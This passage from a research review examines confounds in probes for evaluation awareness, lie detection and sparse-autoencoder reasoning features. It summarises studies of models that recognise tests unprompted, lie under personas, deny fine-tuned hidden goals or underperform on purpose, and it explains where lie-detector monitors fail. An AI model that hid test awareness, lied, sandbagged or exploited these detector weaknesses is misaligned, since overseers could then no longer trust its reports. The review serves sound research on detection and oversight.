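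The probe's mistakes also suggested that it was responding to format. It flagged real users' requests that looked like benchmark problems, such as one to find the three least common values in a list. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to four sets of deception tests, it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. They suggested that models may already recognise such tests as artificial, though a probe for structured text might have given similar results.

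### Crossing context with format

Devbunova tested the format explanation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four groups of prompts. The exam items came from three benchmarks of academic and school questions (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K). The chat requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. The chat requests in exam format were suitable ShareGPT messages that another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The conversational evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

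The standard probe trained only on exam items and chat requests. Exam items were originally about twice as long, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled chat requests to match their lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each group. A second probe trained on all four groups. At layer 24, the two probes classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
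|---|---|---|---|
| Exam items | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational evaluation prompts | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests in exam format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The strongest evidence is that the standard probe's rate rose from 0.0% to 94.5% when the chat requests were rewritten with an exam layout. Each request kept its task, so neither topic nor source can easily explain the change. Formality can't either, because the rate stayed near zero when the requests were rewritten in an academic tone without that layout. The result was nearly identical at every other layer reported, from layer 8 to layer 31.

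However, an exam layout is reasonable evidence of a test. People rarely send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so a model that tracked whether it was being tested might also respond to the rewritten requests. Devbunova therefore claims only that a standard probe can't isolate evaluation awareness from format, not that models lack it.

### Did the second probe learn context?

Devbunova interprets the last column of the table as a recovery, in which the probe learns the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label. But both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so a probe could get nearly everything right by learning what ShareGPT requests are about and how they differ from benchmark questions and MuTual dialogues. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so accuracy on them can't show whether the probe recognises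 a context or a dataset.

The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. The first line of a dialogue, without the question that normally follows, has little or nothing in it to indicate a test. A probe that labels every such line as evaluation has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. For the same reason, the standard probe's 0% on these prompts isn't clearly a failure.

Results on new sources support the same conclusion. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. These are all errors if the label depends on where a prompt came from. If it depends instead on what the text reveals, the classifications could be defended because the prompts read like messages from a malicious user, but by that standard the MuTual lines shouldn't count as evaluation either.

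A better test would leave whole sources out of training, or put the same text in both contexts. For example, an exam question could appear once as a benchmark item and once in a student's request for homework help.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluation or deployment. The best open model had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell to 0.491, from 0.644 on an ordinary set of test and deployment transcripts. It labelled over 90% of the exam items as evaluation but almost none of the chat requests in exam format as deployment, so its answers followed the format too.

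Nayan and colleagues argue that the activations contain a better signal than the answers. They trained probes on SAD and tested them on reworded versions of other SAD prompts. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even where the rewording cut one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. They describe the signal as independent of format, which seems premature because word counts alone reach 0.993 on the original prompts. A reworded multiple-choice question about a model's situation may still differ from a user's request in many of the ways the original question did. Devbunova's four groups would be a harder test for these probes.

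The team also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering toward evaluation or deployment changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions had no such effect. This rules out a general effect of disturbing the model, but the direction that worked may still represent exam format.

### The same task in different framings

Noël's 36 pairs of framings avoid the problem of exam layout, because the task text stays the same. The directions, and the conclusions one would draw about models, still depended heavily on the wording.

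Published studies disagree on whether evaluation awareness, as probes measure it, rises or falls with model size. Noël reproduced both results with four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model by changing only the wording. One evaluation framing described a trial under human supervision. When it was paired with a non-evaluation framing about an agent midway through a user's job, the score rose with model size (correlation +0.94). The score fell with size when the non-evaluation framing described a private everyday chat instead (−0.82). Correlations over four models are usually unreliable, but here the slopes for different framings largely reproduced on separate halves of the test prompts. Two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations, depending on the framing. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would take about nine pairs of framings, even under the generous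 assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to directions. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) had built its direction from 204 questions, each with two different answer letters. For each question, Noël chose at random which answer counted as the evaluation side. The resulting directions carried no information about evaluation but reached 70–116% of the published scores, partly because the score takes the best layer and treats a reversed ranking as equal to a correct one. SAD's two classes also differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction separates them to some extent.

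*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* has a related weakness. Its 16 matched pairs differed in whether the prompt announced a real user or an AI evaluator, which kept many confounds out of the direction. But the test set reintroduced them by comparing real conversations from the WildChat collection with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so they could affect the score. On this test, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models. The researchers also compared the probe's score for each prompt with how far the model's output revealed that it suspected a test. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model and was usually no better than for a random direction.

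### A label for what the model recognised

All these studies label prompts by their source or framing, but a model may fail to notice that a benchmark question is a test, or may suspect a test in an ordinary chat. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to get each prompt's label from the model itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether probes built on the original model could predict the sign from the activations preceding it.

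The results were poor. Four directions from contrasting prompts, including one from the study that supplied the 16 matched pairs, had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. The best trained probe, which learned from reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested, reached 0.661. One contrastive direction scored 0.931 on BBH, a benchmark of reasoning problems, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The same direction scored between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three datasets.

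The label also has problems. Without instructions saying that the prompt was not an evaluation, the sign mostly followed the cues of a test question, appearing in 99.7% of answers on MMLU and only 5.0% on HarmBench. With those instructions, it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset, which suggests that it reflects more than format. But the training examples with the sign came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat, so the model may partly have learned to mark certain kinds of dataset. The probes also came from the model before this training, so some of their failure may reflect changes in its activations.

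The direction that scored 0.931 on BBH could control the sign even on datasets where it didn't predict the sign. On WildChat its AUROC was 0.477, yet adding it at several layers raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing the other way reduced the share to 0.9%. Adding a direction can therefore change what a model does even if ordinary variation along that direction is weak evidence of what the model has recognised.

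## Probes for truth and lying

Work on truth probes began with pairs. Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false, without using human-labeled answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method of Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It completes each yes/no question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe *p* to give each text a probability of being true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Instead, training minimises this loss for each pair:

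[*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0, and including this term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. On average across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered examples before the questions, which lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower that of CCS.

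A yes/no pair is not minimal for truth, because its two texts differ in their last word as well as in truth. Burns and colleagues removed the average effect of that word by subtracting the average "yes" activation from the activation of each "yes" text, and the average "no" activation from that of each "no" text. The remaining difference within a pair is the interaction between the answer and the question, as in the example of France, Italy and their capitals. Truth is one such interaction, but there are others. If each prompt mentions someone's opinion, "yes" may agree with that opinion in some pairs and disagree in others, and subtracting the averages does not remove this difference.

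Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't distinguish between these interactions. For any property that splits the questions into two groups, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 in one group, and do the reverse in the other. Its loss would be exactly zero. The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the team also ran experiments.

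One experiment used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with prompts asking whether film reviews were positive or negative. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly predicted the added word instead, and CCS predicted it perfectly from many of its random starting points. Both members of a pair contained the same word, so the word's own effect should largely have cancelled out. The methods had apparently found an interaction between the word and the answer. When the addition was more realistic, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods predicted Alice's opinion.

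*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that once the yes/no difference is removed, the most prominent remaining feature will be knowledge. Labels remove the need for this assumption and would solve the banana problem, since a random word doesn't predict the right answer. They don't help with properties that correlate with truth in the training data, and those properties have caused most of the trouble for later lie detectors.

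### True and false answers under one persona

Work on lie detectors often defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, whether or not the speaker intends to mislead. Role-play makes even this definition hard to apply to a language model, which can argue as a climate scientist in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in the next. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the beliefs of the default assistant, meaning the answers the model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it calls the Earth flat, even if nobody is deceived. They chose the definition for safety reasons, because the user sees the same false content either way.

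They created 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as the flat-earther, five are from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. A short system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, sets up each persona. Each persona had about 100 yes/no questions, for a total of 1,486. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two Google models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, answered every question in one sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, which produced 8,916 responses. An AI judge and then the first author checked that the assistant's answers were right and that the personas' answers clearly contradicted them.

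Most of the eight earlier probes did well on these responses, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a persona's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The shared-persona condition puts both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, a prompt describing the model as a staunch conspiracy theorist is followed by a question about whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, and then by either the true answer or the false one.

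The table lists probes by their training data and gives their AUROCs on Llama for ranking true answers above false ones. One of the eight probes appears in two versions, and the last row is a new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. An instruction pair presents the same fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The last three columns are separate tests, explained below.

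| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, main direction of difference | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instruction pairs, trained classifier | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
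| Characters with or without a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
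| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under a shared persona, the classifier trained on instruction pairs dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe dropped from 0.901 to 0.328, both below chance. The DolusChat probe barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data paired a true and a false answer within one context, so the probe couldn't have learned to rely on the prompt.

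The scores may have dropped because the model didn't write the true answers under the persona's prompt, and probes may do badly on text that a model wouldn't have produced. To check, the team also put both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answers are the unnatural ones. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there. Together with the shared-persona condition, this check forms a factorial design that crosses truth with the prompt. A probe for truth should rank the same sentences the same way under both prompts, while a probe for whether an answer suits its prompt should reverse its ranking, as the "Did you lie?" probe did. The DolusChat probe scored 0.986 with the assistant's prompt and 0.901 with the personas' prompts, so its ranking depended mostly on truth.

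### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

The shared-persona condition removes one confound but adds others. After a persona's prompt, the false answer is the one the model is more likely to give, the one the persona believes and the one that follows the instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these properties, in which the false answer always has the property and the true answer never does.

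- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of this, the false answer to the next question is far more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt states that the reply may agree or disagree with the character.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires a particular format, such as square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.

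Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but one scored below 0.4 on compliance. The exception was the probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956. It had ranked most false answers above true ones on the original responses, so its high compliance score probably doesn't show that it detects truth.

The DolusChat probe's score of 0.032 on compliance is more surprising, because its training data is close to minimal pairs. Each example has a system prompt containing some facts, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer to it (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). One possible reason for the low score is that the truthful answers repeat what the prompt states and the deceptive ones contradict it, so whether an answer is true still varies with whether it fits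 the prompt. The score also depends on the model, since a probe trained on the same data scored 0.989 on this test in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. Good pairs from one domain also don't guarantee good results in another. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that false alarms rose steeply when a detector was trained on a different dataset from the one containing the answers it had to classify.

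A probe can respond to truth and still score near zero on compliance. As with exam layout in the earlier worked example, the AUROC can fall to 0 because the confound affects the probe's score more than truth does. Measuring the effect of truth would require the two missing combinations, right answers in the required format and wrong answers in the other format. The test does show that these probes can't be trusted when truth and compliance conflict.

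The probes built from a single pair, where side effects can't average out, did badly overall. Yet the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scored perfectly on persona belief but was close to chance on the original responses, so passing one small test of 200 examples is also weak evidence.

### A probe trained against its confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues then designed training data to break these links. They trained a new probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated forms. They added questions with an instruction that leads to the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is yes, and included both answers as examples. The false answer follows the instruction, and the models gave it over 99% of the probability.

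The new probe scored 0.976 under a shared persona and 1.000 on all three tests. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since it was trained to discount those properties. The shared-persona score is more informative because the personas and most of their topics were new to the probe, although the same confounds apply. In a comparison on the same topics, adding the forced wrong answers raised the shared-persona AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000. Better contrasts therefore improved the probe without a more powerful classifier.

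The probe's average scores were at least 0.900 in the Gemma models, but it did worse on fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but 0.171 under a shared persona. None of the three confounds seems to explain this failure, which suggests that some confounds remain unknown.

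### When truth and output carry the same label

If a model answers truthfully in every training example, "what is true" and "what the model will say" always have the same label. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. It is the case described earlier in which two properties always change together.

Jayabahu studied probes for truth and lying with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe on allies to predict either one gives the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

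One model, Gemma-2-9B after training with rewards for playing the game, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rivals, averaged over three training runs, which means it predicted the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

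Aliasing means that the training data don't settle which property a probe will follow, so the probe may still follow the right one. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes on one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. The first was trained on that version's own ally trials and the second on those of a reference prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A researcher could not have used accuracy on honest examples to choose between them.

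The recovery is limited evidence. The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a real model may not have. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe could be reading a copy left over from the input. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance until after layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed, but none of the models lied reliably in this version.

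### Instructions to lie, and honest texts that resemble lies

Many lie detectors learn from instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The model reads "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person", followed by the same statement, and the probe learns to classify which instruction came first. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, so it includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the statement true or false. This is a good minimal pair for the instruction, but the label doesn't depend on whether the statement is a lie.

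The wording of that instruction affects a probe's performance more than the facts, the layer or the choice of tokens. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying all four. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other factors explained more than 3%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Noël similarly found that directions for evaluation awareness depend on their framing.

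The standard instructions gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on one part of MASK, the honesty benchmark, where models contradict facts they know. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are different types of deception and that no single probe will detect all of them. Their averages over ten datasets are 0.689 for the standard instructions, 0.721 for the best single alternative, and 0.797 when they chose the best instructions for each dataset. The last figure is optimistic because they chose and scored those instructions on the same data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises a related hypothesis that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain.

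If a probe has learned what deceptive settings look like, it should raise false alarms on honest texts that resemble them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues tested this in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). They took two published probes for Llama-3.3-70B, one trained on instruction pairs and one on role-played deception, and ran them on responses that weren't meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing "Wrong Answers Only" or rehearsing an actor's line. They flagged fewer than 36% when it translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When it spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

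Whether all of these are errors depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. An answer in "Wrong Answers Only" is false and the model presumably knows it, so it counts as a lie under von Klinski and colleagues' definition. A detector of falsehood should flag it, and flagging it is an error only for a detector of the intent to deceive. The results of the rehearsal test are harder to excuse. The test reuses lines that the model originally produced as lies, such as a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery, and changes the setting so that the model is only reciting them. The probes still flagged nearly all of these lines, even though nobody was lying.

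The opposite worry is that probes trained on instructed lies will miss the lies models tell without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompts for the instructed cases included an instruction to deceive or to be honest, while those for the spontaneous cases included only a reason to deceive. The directions for the two kinds partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

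Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous cases. When distinguishing fabrications, omissions and honest answers, probes trained on instructed cases classified most spontaneous deception as honest. They correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but more than 99% of honest answers.

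The labeling method may explain the asymmetry. Instructed examples get their labels from the prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. An AI judge labels spontaneous examples by reading the response, and the probe can't use the instruction as a shortcut. Luikham suggests a similar explanation, but adds that spontaneous deception may be subtler, which would make it better training for easier cases. The study covers one model and uses scenarios written by another.

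### Changing the answer, the model or the question

Researchers can't vary lying without also changing the answer, the model or the question. Each of these changes introduces a different confound, so a result that holds across several designs is more convincing than a result from only one.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. The team trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of setting, balancing truthful and false examples and controlling for length. Much of the data uses a factorial design, in which an honest or deceptive answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and then either "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so neither the last word nor the honesty of the first answer predicts by itself whether the last reply is true. Some of the probes are also far more powerful than the linear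 ones above and read many tokens and layers at once.

One of their tests kept the question the same and varied the model's answer. They picked multiple-choice questions to which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. Then they added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled until they had one reply that kept the model's original answer and one that switched. This gave 197 to 601 questions, depending on the model. The probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, their best probe separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly.

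This is strong evidence that the probe can detect something beyond the topic or the prompt. But within each pair, the deceptive reply is also the one that followed the hint, so this test alone can't separate lying from following the hint. On these larger models, using the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the follow-up question worked about as well as the probe.

Another test varied the model instead of the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used versions of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions denied having the same goal, and the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. The probe separated the true denials from the lies with an AUROC of 0.995. The transcripts had the same structure and the same denial, so neither wording nor format explains the result. The probe's training data also didn't include these goals, so it couldn't have learned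 them as a shortcut.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each of eight versions' denials of the goal it had with its denials of goals it didn't have. The probe separated the two with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, a little above 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. The model's own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. One version promoted a fictional company, but only to users the prompt identified as enterprise customers. The probe detected its denials to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997 but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal, which would make these denials honest by the persona's beliefs, though not by those of the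 model as a whole.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compares identical replies from the same model to different questions. The data come from a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from true replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without any probe. The team therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true.

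Directions computed from role-played deceptive and honest personas had ranked lies well on much of the benchmark. But when the lies and the honest answers were identical denials, the three main directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen, barely reached the top of the random range on Gemma, and succeeded in one case on Mistral. The team built a second direction, the "knowledge direction", from 60 questions that a model can answer and 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth.

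The questions used to build that direction still differ in ways other than whether the model knows the answer. A classifier given only their text told the two groups apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a later set with matched questions. The lies and the honest denials in the test also answer different questions. The direction may therefore partly reflect how familiar a topic is, which is usually correlated with knowing the answer but distinct from it.

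## Features and vectors found by comparing two sets of texts

Researchers can also look for a concept without training a probe. They collect texts with the concept and texts without it, record the model's activations on both sets, and keep either the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that differ most between the sets or the difference between the mean activations. The features and the vector can both reflect other differences between the two sets as well as the concept.

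Two projects from 2026 used this method. One looked for features that represent reasoning, and none of the features it found passed its tests. The other built vectors for emotions, which passed a test with a close minimal pair but have not been tested as hard as the reasoning features were.

### Choosing features for reasoning

Several teams have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they found by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with text in which it doesn't. But the reasoning text also tends to contain words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features in the same way and then tested whether they respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it.

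Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with written-out reasoning. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, used up to 64 tokens of each, and recorded every feature's highest activation in every text. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / pooled standard deviation

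A *d* of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. For each combination of model, layer and collection, the 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. Their average *d* in the main experiments was between 0.675 and 1.043, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

Worked mathematics differs from a web page in topic, layout and tone as well as in reasoning. The candidates also depended heavily on the choice of collection. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from one collection also appeared among those from the other. If the candidates tracked reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped much more.

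### Why sparsity favours a cue word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for wording. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

*h* = *a·v*₁ + *b·g*

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning texts, such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and *b* sets its size. The dictionary *W* contains exactly these *k* directions, all at right angles, so a perfect reconstruction is possible. The autoencoder then chooses the weights *z* that minimise

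‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a penalty *λ* that keeps most of them at zero.

The solution moves every weight toward zero by *λ*/2, and sets it to zero if it was already smaller than that. The cue loses *λ*/2 once and otherwise survives. The varied content is split into *k* − 1 parts with a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1), so when *k* is large, nearly every part falls below the threshold. The theorem limits how much of the content's squared length survives on average:

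E‖*z*₂,…,*z*ₖ‖² ≤ *b*² · √(2/π) · exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = *λ*√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and let *λ* be 0.2. The cue's weight falls from 1 to 0.9, whatever the value of *k*. With 100 directions for the content, about 15% of the content's squared length remains, and with 900 only about 0.04% does. The theorem's upper limits are higher, at 48% and 0.3%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest weights.

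The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the autoencoder would preserve that direction just as well as the cue. Sparsity favours whatever stays the same across texts, which could be a word or a concept. In this model, a plain difference of means would also keep only the cue, because the varied content averages to zero. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, since it describes a fixed dictionary and not how an autoencoder learns one.

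### Adding the cue without the reasoning

For each candidate, the team found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In some versions, they put three tokens at the start, spread them through the text or replaced other words with them. In others, they inserted short sequences. The original and altered texts form a minimal pair for the confound, because they differ only in the inserted tokens and neither contains reasoning.

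For each feature, the team computed Cohen's *d* between the original and altered texts, using the most effective type of insertion. They called an effect large if *d* was at least 0.8 and counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if *d* was at least 0.2. The table gives five examples, all with the mathematics collection.

| Model | Layer | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with at least a weak effect |
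|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 22 | 63% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 22 | 23% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 46% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 2% | 56% |

The study covered 22 configurations, including two that ranked the features by other measures. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven, and across all 22 the range was 43% to 96%. These percentages include many small effects, especially in the Gemma 2 models.

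A feature that responds to the tokens most associated with it is not always faulty. A good feature for dogs should respond to the word "dog". The result counts against reasoning features because inserting "wait" into a web page doesn't add reasoning to it. However, a feature could respond to both the cue and the reasoning. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, the insertions raised the candidates' average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning text. The median rose only to 68.5, less than half of the 144.2 on reasoning text, so for many features the cue accounted for only part of the response.

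### Counterexamples written by a language model

Features with a *d* below 0.2 went on to a harder test. If a configuration had more than 20 such features, a random sample of 20 was tested. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's top tokens and the reasoning texts that most activated it, and generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary texts containing the suspected pattern and paraphrased the reasoning texts.

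An ordinary text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five ordinary texts and five paraphrases per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives. It then classified the feature using all the evidence.

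None of the 248 features in the main experiments passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. One feature responded to sentences about what someone first needs to do to reach a goal, including directions to a ruined temple. Another responded to an account of filtering a colony's water supply "effectively" and "comprehensively", but not to a paraphrased explanation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7.

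The original comparison included only reasoning with its usual wording and ordinary text without that wording. The insertions and Gemini's texts add the two missing combinations, the wording without reasoning and reasoning without the wording. Together, the four combinations form a rough factorial design, although Gemini chose its texts to make each feature fail.

### How to read zero out of 248

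The criterion is strict, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. If a feature wrongly responded to just 10% of the texts written to trigger it falsely, 50 attempts would still produce at least three false positives 89% of the time. Most features failed much faster, though. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of these needed no more than two. For those features, at least three in ten of the attempts of each kind succeeded, so the number of attempts allowed is unlikely to explain why they failed.

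The labels are more open to dispute. Gemini both wrote the texts and decided which ones contained reasoning. Some of the supposedly ordinary texts describe plans, such as wrapping plates separately before packing them, and planning is arguably a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases also replace a person's step-by-step thinking with a short explanation. A researcher who claimed only to have found a feature for explicit planning might count many of these "errors" as correct.

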